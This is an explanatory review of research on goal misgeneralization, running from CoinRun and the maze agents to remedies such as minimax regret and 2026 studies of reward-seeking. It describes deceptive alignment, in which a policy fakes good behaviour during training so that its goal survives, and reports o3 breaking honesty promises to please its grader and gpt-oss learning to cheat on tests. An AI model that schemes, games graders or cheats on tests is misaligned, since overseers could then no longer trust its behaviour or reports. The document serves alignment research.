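Besides the absence of search, another advantage of the idea was its use of Procgen. The games were already a standard benchmark for generalization, so researchers could compare results without first learning an unfamiliar environment, and the CoinRun team released its code. Much of the later experimental work reused the same games or the same trained networks. Armstrong and colleagues reran CoinRun, Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the second maze, and Turner's group examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The benchmark probably explains these follow-ups better than any choice of terminology.

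The videos also helped, because a viewer can see within a few seconds that the agent has run past the coin, and anyone writing about AI risk can describe the experiment in two sentences. DeepMind made a page of clips to go with its paper and labeled the CoinRun ones as cherry-picked, which is reasonable for illustrations when the paper reports averages over many episodes. Clips like these may explain why CoinRun became the usual example, though they would not have been enough on their own to produce new research.

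ICML accepted the CoinRun paper before DeepMind published its own paper or its post for general readers in October 2022, so DeepMind's support came too late to explain this first success, though Rohin Shah had advised the team from early on. DeepMind's backing is a much better explanation for why the term later appeared in safety plans and reports. Its examples also extended the idea to language models.

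These explanations are largely compatible with the original one. The team's claim concerned behavior, so they could support it with a standard benchmark and a short video. If they had claimed to have produced a misaligned mesa-optimizer, a clip of an agent running past a coin would not have shown it, and reviewers could fairly have asked for evidence of internal search. Dropping internal search therefore seems to have mattered mainly because it made the claim testable with ordinary tools. It is difficult to say whether machine learning researchers also found the new language more appealing, since nobody presented the same experiments to them in the old language.

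### Is it only distribution shift?

Treating goal misgeneralization as a robustness problem left it open to the objection that it was nothing new. Researchers had long known that models fail when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues had described how networks learn shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and others had described underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on data like the training data but behave differently once people use them.

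The two concepts apply to different experiments. The 100 maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained differed only in their random seeds, yet about half preferred a red line and the rest preferred a green one. This is a very pure case of underspecification, because chance determined which of two equally successful solutions each agent learned in training. In CoinRun, agents with different seeds all went to the right-hand end. Training did not determine which goal they would learn either, but the learning method consistently favored the same one. This is closer to the example of the stars and moons, which a fully connected network always sorted by location. A designer could detect the problem in the maze by training several agents and looking for disagreement, but the same check would have found nothing wrong in CoinRun.

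Neither team disputed that goal misgeneralization resembles other robustness failures, and Shah and colleagues call it a specific form of robustness failure in their abstract. In reply to the objection, Koch and colleagues pointed out that a model that relies on a spurious correlation can fail in two ways, with different consequences. It can become incompetent, like a self-driving car that fails to brake, or it can competently pursue something else. They argued that the damage from incompetence is limited, whereas an agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

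The reply is sound as an argument about capable systems, but CoinRun doesn't demonstrate it. An agent that runs past the coin and an agent that falls into a chasm both score zero, and the competent one does slightly better on average because it survives long enough to bump into more coins. In the calculation above, $H$ is zero here, so more skill can never hurt. DeepMind's imitating agent is better evidence, because competence did make its result worse. It followed an anti-expert so faithfully that it scored far below a random policy. Incompetence can also do great harm, as with the car that fails to brake, and even if the damage has a limit, that limit may be high.

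The claim that goal misgeneralization needs its own remedies has mixed support. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann gave a good reason to think that some standard improvements would make the problem worse. But the remedy that worked in CoinRun was more varied training data, which a robustness researcher would have tried first. The new concept's contribution was a reason to measure competence and goals separately, because a designer who saw only that the score fell when the coin moved might have spent months improving the agent's jumping.

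### A distinction that training never showed

Some readers thought the agents had done nothing wrong. One comment on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* objected that DeepMind's first example suddenly changes the agent's environment and gives it no chance to learn, "so of course it fails". The commenter considered the examples failures of capability and thought they gave no new reason to expect rebellious or deceptive AI. No learner could have told from ordinary CoinRun levels whether the designers wanted it to reach the coin or the end of the level.

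Koch and colleagues anticipated this objection. They conceded that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but replied that this is what makes the problem difficult. They compared the agent to an observer in inverse reinforcement learning, because the rewards it receives are consistent with many possible goals. Amin and Singh had shown that an observer can narrow down the possibilities by watching the same agent in environments that work differently. For a learning agent, the equivalent is training on more varied levels.

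This answer is convincing as far as it goes, because the objection is about blame, and a user who wants coins doesn't get them whoever is at fault. The objection does show that "misgeneralization" is a slightly unfair word, since it suggests that the agent drew a worse conclusion than it should have. The 2021 paper also describes a case where designers could not simply supply the missing experience, because a finite training run can't include an endless episode. A company trains a factory agent on episodes of fixed length, then runs it in a real factory, where the episode never ends and the readings slowly drift.

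A person who had played only ordinary CoinRun levels would probably still go for a moved coin, because people know from other games what coins are for. This suggests a more hopeful version of the objection, that the ambiguity might disappear as AI improves, because a system with broad knowledge of the world ought to understand what its designers wanted. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* answers that training, not the model, selects the goals, so a model can understand the designers' intention perfectly without acting on it. Knowledge is therefore not sufficient, but it might still make the intended goal easier for training to find. That seems quite likely for goals that people often write about.

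*Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training, raises a different doubt. It defines goal misgeneralization as learning a goal other than the specified one, but questions in a footnote whether anyone can identify a single, privileged "specified goal". In CoinRun, the reward function makes the goal clear enough. In the second maze, a designer who rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line may never have considered whether a red line should count. The program recorded only that the agent had touched a particular object.

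### Examples built to fail

Another objection is that the experimenters set up the failures they reported. They chose environments where two goals coincided in training, separated the goals in testing and found that the agent had learned the wrong one. Shah and colleagues conceded that examples designed this way reveal little about how often such failures occur in practice. Koch and colleagues had conceded something similar the year before. Their experiments established that such failures exist and illustrated some of the causes, but did not prove that the failures would occur in problems people cared about.

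The objection applies to some examples more than others. The team built its first maze around a piece of cheese that never moved, and it deliberately made keys scarce in the keys-and-chests game. But it trained its CoinRun agent on the game as OpenAI had released it, with every coin already at the right-hand end, and contrived only the test, in which it moved the coins. The model that Hilton and colleagues had published for other purposes also ran past moved coins. CoinRun was a carefully made benchmark, and it still contained an unplanned regularity. One would expect to find others in larger training environments, where nobody can list all the regularities.

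Even so, a list of successful demonstrations can't show how often goal misgeneralization occurs. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose a set of environments in advance, look for every feature that accompanies the reward, break each feature's link to the reward in turn, and report all the results, including the agents that pursued the intended goal and those that stopped acting competently. Neither 2022 paper attempted this. The argument that the problem will be common rests instead on its necessary conditions being easy to meet, which shows that failures are possible in many settings but not that they are likely.

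Extrapolating to future systems adds uncertainty. One researcher whom Hadshar quotes described the arguments about misalignment as a difficult extrapolation, because they depend on predicting how systems generalize, which is notoriously hard. The same review includes a comment that the evidence for goal-directedness is weaker. These are fair descriptions of the evidence in 2023, but they do not particularly favor optimism, because predicting that larger systems will generalize as intended is also an extrapolation.

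### Possible, but which goal?

For anyone designing a system, the concept's most serious weakness is that it does not predict what the system will learn. It implies that an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels might go for either the coin or the end of the level. After the test, researchers use it to name what happened. Shah and colleagues also concede this.

The factors that the early papers listed, such as a proxy's simplicity, are plausible but hard to apply beforehand. A coin is simple to see and running right is simple to do, and the papers did not specify which kind of simplicity matters more. When the agent in the second maze chose color over shape, the team attributed the choice to the agent's inductive biases, which is true by definition.

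Ngo, Chan and Mindermann proposed as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. The rule can't predict which goal an agent will learn in ordinary CoinRun, where both goals are perfectly correlated with reward. In the first maze, it would favor reaching the cheese once Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position near the corner, because only that goal was then always rewarded. But the agents kept relying on location unless the variation was large. Other things were presumably not equal, but without a way to weigh them the rule can't be used to forecast much. It is more useful for very broad claims. For example, many tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so Ngo and colleagues think training could repeatedly reinforce that goal across otherwise unrelated tasks.

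Dorn and colleagues used a simple environment to study what determines which goal an agent pursues. Their agents could receive explicit instructions about some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. The researchers found the choice "often inexplicable", but tentatively proposed that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions. If so, asking which goal an agent has learned may be the wrong question, because the answer changes from one level to the next.

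One can reply that a new field has to identify a phenomenon before it can predict it, and that later researchers did begin to forecast which goals training would produce. This is reasonable, but it leaves the answer to later work. Until then, the concept was most useful for prompting researchers to ask which features had always accompanied the reward and to test the system without them.

### What the experiments left out

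Langosco and colleagues state that their paper neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. They were right, so persuading people that goal misgeneralization was a problem did not provide evidence for mesa-optimization. The CoinRun results neither support nor undermine Hubinger's suspicion that dangerous capability requires search.

The largest gap concerns deception. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a mesa-optimizer that behaves well only until the threat of modification has passed. To illustrate how this could arise, Ngo and colleagues describe a policy whose trainers reward one action while its own goal favors another. If the policy plans only for the present, it takes the action it favors, earns little reward, and training changes it, but if it plans far enough ahead, it takes the rewarded action throughout training so that its goal survives and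 it can act on that goal afterward.

How far ahead it looks makes an enormous difference. Suppose the policy could take its favored action 5 times before training removed the preference, or wait 10,000 steps until training ends and then take it 1,000 times. If it gives future steps full weight, waiting is worth 1,000 and acting now is worth 5. If it discounts each later step by the factor of 0.999 used to train the CoinRun agent, waiting is worth only

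$$0.999^{10000} \times \frac{1 - 0.999^{1000}}{1 - 0.999} \approx 0.03$$

and it would act now. A policy trained with that discount factor need not have learned to value the future in the same way, but the example shows that deceptive alignment requires a good deal more than a wrong goal.

Distribution shift also has a different role here, because a deceptive system already deceives during training and needs the shift only as a signal that it can stop pretending. Ngo and colleagues tested a small part of the ability to recognize such a signal. They gave GPT-4 the opening paragraphs of 10 news articles from 2020 and 2023 and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It was right about all 10. When they removed the dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers, and it often reasoned from details such as someone having changed jobs. The test measured only whether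 the model could recognize text from after its main training data ended, which is easier than telling a safety test from real use.

*Scheming AIs* accordingly calls goal misgeneralization and scheming "importantly distinct". Its classification has a separate category for models that have learned an unintended goal but are not trying to do well in training for some further purpose. The CoinRun agent belongs there, because it would run past a coin in the middle of a level even during training, where the lost reward would begin to correct it.

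## 2023 to 2026: can training be made to select the intended goal?

In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues suggested three ways to make goal misgeneralization less likely: training on more varied situations, building systems that keep several hypotheses about their goal, and learning enough about inductive biases to influence which goal training produces. Varied training had already worked in CoinRun, but the experimenters knew to vary the coin's position. In the original game, the coin is also always next to a tall wall and after the last obstacle, and an agent could have learned to rely on either fact. Nobody can list every such regularity in a large training environment, so researchers looked for methods that don't require a list.

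### Two hypotheses about the coin

Armstrong and colleagues tried keeping more than one hypothesis about what was being rewarded. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, learning which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly heading right and receiving no reward, and saved the images from its first 50 time steps. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

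The new levels help because they separate the coin from the wall. Such methods search for rules that agree on the training data but disagree on new data, and nobody has to label the new data or know beforehand what has changed.

The researchers then trained one agent to maximize the average of the two candidates. For another, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, and the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of the coin reward. All the agents then faced 50,000 levels with moved coins:

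| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random policy that mostly moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent told which candidate is right | 71.70% |

The best agent went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for outsiders to build on. The person's choice is a small piece of new reward information, so the paper's claim that the method uses none is true only of the averaging agent.

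Ten yes-or-no questions to a person are enough to choose among about 1,000 candidate goals, if each answer rules out half of those remaining. It is harder to make sure that the intended goal is among the candidates. Averaging works less well when no single course of action does fairly well under every candidate.

### GPT-4 as a supervisor in the maze

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested whether a language model could identify the proxy goal. They used the maze in which a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese near the upper right corner, and varied the region where the cheese could appear from size 1 to size 10.

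They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 some of the agent's routes and prompted it for ways the setup might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the training levels did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers set aside the other possible problems it listed, such as moving walls and decoy cheeses.

Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that they could not take the obvious next step of training the agent on mazes with the cheese anywhere, as might be the case if designers had no reward function for those mazes. They used such mazes only to record 158 of the agent's routes, and asked GPT-4 to choose between the routes in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 chose the second option 56 percent of the time and the first 43 percent, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward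 model, a network that predicts these preferences, and used its output as the reward for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

The agent did better than an ordinary agent in the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes and about as well for the other three. The largest gain was at size 4. At size 1, where the cheese never moved, the new reward made no difference. An agent seeking the corner and an agent seeking the cheese take the same routes through those mazes, so any reward based only on the route gives them the same score, however good the supervisor's judgment is.

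GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the 50 mazes it tried, and none of those it solved needed more than three moves. It was better at judging whether a given route reached the cheese, and was right in 77 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory found this promising for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The maze was an easy test of that idea, because researchers had already published the proxy and the prompt specifically asked about failures to generalize.

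### Average reward and worst regret

Both methods still train the agent to maximize its average return over the training levels, and a rare level has little effect on that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different aim. David Krueger, who had worked on the CoinRun paper, was a coauthor.

The regret of a policy π on a level ℓ is the difference between the best return anyone could expect there and the return the policy can expect:

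$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average value of V. Minimax regret looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\ell}\; G(\pi;\ell)$$

This is like a game in which an adversary picks the levels. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, the adversary keeps picking mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the agent goes for the cheese.

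Suppose 1 percent of training levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, and an agent that follows the proxy loses 1 point on each of them. Its average loss is

$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

while its worst regret is 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could easily accept this agent. Training that stops within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst regret could not.

The adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing the agent's score because some mazes are impossible to solve. If walls surround the cheese, every agent scores zero. An adversary looking for low scores would keep choosing such mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. An adversary looking for regret has no reason to choose them, since their regret is zero when no agent could do better.

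### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was zero and β was close to 1.

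The first theorem concerns standard training that gets within ε of the best average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this threshold in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than βC on average. This is because a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 1 and C is 0.9, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.9 in deployment.

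The second theorem says that if training brings a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's return in deployment is also within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels there. The basic version assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters or if the adversary fails to find the worst levels.

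The first theorem shows that a wrong goal is possible but does not predict that training will produce it. An agent that perfectly maximized its average reward would correct its behavior even on a level that appeared once in 100,000 episodes, because doing so would slightly raise the average. Minimax regret has an advantage when such levels exist because real training is imperfect. When α is zero, even perfect standard training leaves the goal undetermined.

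The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can choose. Designers do not need to know what the proxy is, but they need a simulator or another source of levels where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior. The reward must also be correct on those levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in unusual cases.

### What happened in the gridworlds

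No practical method finds exactly the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, so the researchers tested approximate methods in three small mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the dish is the proxy. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, though some agents trained on none and others only on distinguishing levels.

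The researchers compared standard training with two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and repeatedly trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also creates variants of those levels by making small random changes. Each adversary used either the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level as an estimate of the best possible return, or the true maximum, which a separate program calculated by solving the level.

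With standard training, agents pursued the corner or overvalued keys until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. For the dish, 1 percent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 percent greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun but had not tried smaller nonzero shares, so the new results show that a little variation does not always help.

Every method with an adversary trained the agent to pursue the cheese in the corner maze when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. As the theory suggests, the adversaries usually did this by training the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mix. ACCEL with the true maximum succeeded in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

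The less advanced methods failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. Replay cannot repeat a level it has never drawn, and the changes ACCEL made in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In further tests, ACCEL was allowed to make such changes, and it could then prevent the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. This is the most encouraging result for a designer who has not noticed the proxy. But it depends on random changes affecting the right feature, which is more likely when that feature is the position of a piece of cheese than when it is something the simulator does not represent.

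ACCEL also did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests game when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own record. An example shows why. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent has never opened more than 1 chest there. If it still opens 1, its estimated regret is

$$1 - 1 = 0$$

although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. On an ordinary level it may once have opened 3 chests and now average 2.5, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary therefore prefers the ordinary level, where the agent has little to learn. An agent with the wrong goal rarely stumbles on the best result, so the estimate tends to be worst on just those levels that would reveal the problem. The program that calculated the true maximum could do so only because these mazes are simple enough to solve.

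### Predicting the goal from the training history

Better knowledge of inductive biases would let designers predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young found that their maze agents had consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training. They also tried to predict those preferences from each agent's training history alone. For this they expanded their collection to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, for a total of about 8 million episodes across all agents.

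Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the neural network with a few numbers that determine which object the agent prefers. It simulates training by adjusting only these numbers, step by step, so that the agent reaches its training goal more reliably. The simulation is then used to forecast how the real agent will choose. Brown and Young report that these forecasts are highly accurate, including for types of training history they had not used to fit the method.

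The method also helps explain an effect of the order of training. When an agent trained on one goal and then on another that shared a feature with it, the agent came to value the shared feature more and gave the new feature much less value than it otherwise would have. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the value of an object be the sum of the values of its features, and let the probability that the agent goes to it be

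$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where v is the object's value. The pressure to increase v is proportional to p(1 − p). If an agent that has never trained on anything starts to learn about a red cross, v is 0 and the pressure is 0.25. If earlier training on a red diamond has already given red a value of 2, the pressure starts at about 0.105, so the agent learns to value crosses less than half as fast. It already goes to the red cross most of the time because the cross is red.

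If the new levels still contain an old proxy, further training may strengthen it and leave the agent with little incentive to learn anything else. It would be better to separate the proxy from the intended goal at the start of training.

Brown and Young come closer than the 2022 papers to predicting which goal an agent will learn, but they do so in a world of 4 colors and 6 shapes, where they knew that color and shape were the features that could matter. A forecast for a large system would need a similar list of features. Varied training was hard to rely on because it needed such a list too.

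### A proxy that always earns full reward

The remedies so far depend on finding a situation in which the proxy earns less reward than the intended goal. For a language model, the proxy could be whatever the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training, will reward. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to work out what the grader will reward can behave identically to one that cares about the task and earn the same score on every task. Its worst-case regret is then zero, so minimax regret would not rule it out either.

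This behavior is called reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is roughly another name for specification gaming. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A programming model might notice that it could cheat on its tests, but solve the problem properly because it suspects a grader would catch it. That model would be seeking reward without hacking it, and nothing in its training record would look wrong.

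*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks. A reward-seeker should follow the grader's preference in both cases, whereas a model that is not seeking the grader's reward should follow the leaders'.

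The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of training the model to believe it, but a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. In one example, a model recognized a stated preference as a trap and chose the other option. Beliefs that come from training are less likely to raise that suspicion.

The team applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish a programming task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

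| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference is more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length. That is probably why both made broken promises much rarer than before in the earlier version. The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. If it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

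Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's behavior changed comparatively little during training. This comparison is a control, because a model that had only become more responsive to documents in general would have shown a similar increase in both cases.

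After gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, learned in training to cheat on tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Unlike the 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralization, the definition of reward-seeking refers to what happens inside a model. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about that grader. They did not have to locate the representation in the network, because they could change the model's beliefs about the grader and measure the effect on its behavior. The method does not show why a model follows the grader, so a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants to avoid being modified would both count as reward-seekers.

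The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training does not automatically produce reward-seeking. The o3 comparison follows a single training run of one model, so it does not test whether larger models seek reward more.

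### Which traits spread during training

In the month before vigji's test, two groups published mathematical accounts of why training makes some traits more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait, z, when the number of copies that each individual leaves is w:

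$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The trait need not cause success, only accompany it. Suppose half of a model's answers end with a polite phrase, and 60 percent of those are correct, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the share of polite answers would rise after one round to

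$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

although nobody rewarded politeness. Real training methods adjust the probabilities differently, but the study's toy experiment shows the same pattern. An unrewarded trait rose when it was correlated with the quality of an action and fell when the correlation was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, it could not change at all. A proxy therefore has to appear in a system's behavior to some degree before training can select it.

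Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they had previously made only in words. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

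Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a model trains for 100,000 episodes, divided equally among N kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets

$$\frac{100{,}000}{N}$$

episodes of practice, which is 10,000 if there are 10 kinds of task and 100 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 100,000 episodes either way. Hubinger and colleagues had used nearly the same argument in 2019 to explain why varied tasks might favor an internal search over ready-made habits.

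A post called *Physics of RL* develops the idea in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. On logarithmic scales of initial probability and variety, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so multiplying the variety by some fixed factor can offset each tenfold drop in the initial probability. The post offers this as a hypothesis about language models and does not measure it in one.

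### Is varied training still good advice?

The prediction qualifies the 2022 advice without overturning it. Moving the coin still works for a CoinRun agent, which cannot represent a grader and can only pursue goals such as coins, walls and directions. A language model can pursue more goals, including reward itself. Training it on new kinds of task makes each narrow proxy less useful, but does not discourage a strategy that earns full reward on every task. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that wider training would remove reward-seeking.

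Doing what the developers intend also works everywhere, so variety should favor it over narrow habits too. Whether training favors this strategy or reward-seeking depends partly on where the model starts and partly on the graders' mistakes. If every grader is accurate, both strategies receive the same reward. If graders reward the wrong behavior in 1 percent of tasks, and a model that does the right thing loses 1 point on each, a reward-seeker has an average advantage of 0.01 points per task. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels created an incentive of about that size in favor of the intended goal, and it was enough to change what agents pursued. An equally small incentive in favor of reward-seeking might matter as much in a language model, although nobody has shown that it does.

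Flawed graders would also make minimax regret counterproductive. An adversary looking for high regret would select the tasks where an honest model falls furthest below the best available score. With a faulty grader, those include tasks where cheating raises the score, and the agent would train on them more often. Graders may therefore have to improve before searches for difficult tasks become more aggressive.

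Some evidence on language models is more favorable to varied training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. OpenAI reports that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behavior, including in areas outside the training data, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Such broad improvement would be unexpected if the models had learned only narrow habits.

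But a competent reward-seeker could do well on the same benchmarks, because most tests of good behavior include a grader it can try to satisfy. Researchers could find out which strategy the models had learned by giving two copies opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as the Apollo and OpenAI team did with o3, and checking whether both copies still told the truth.
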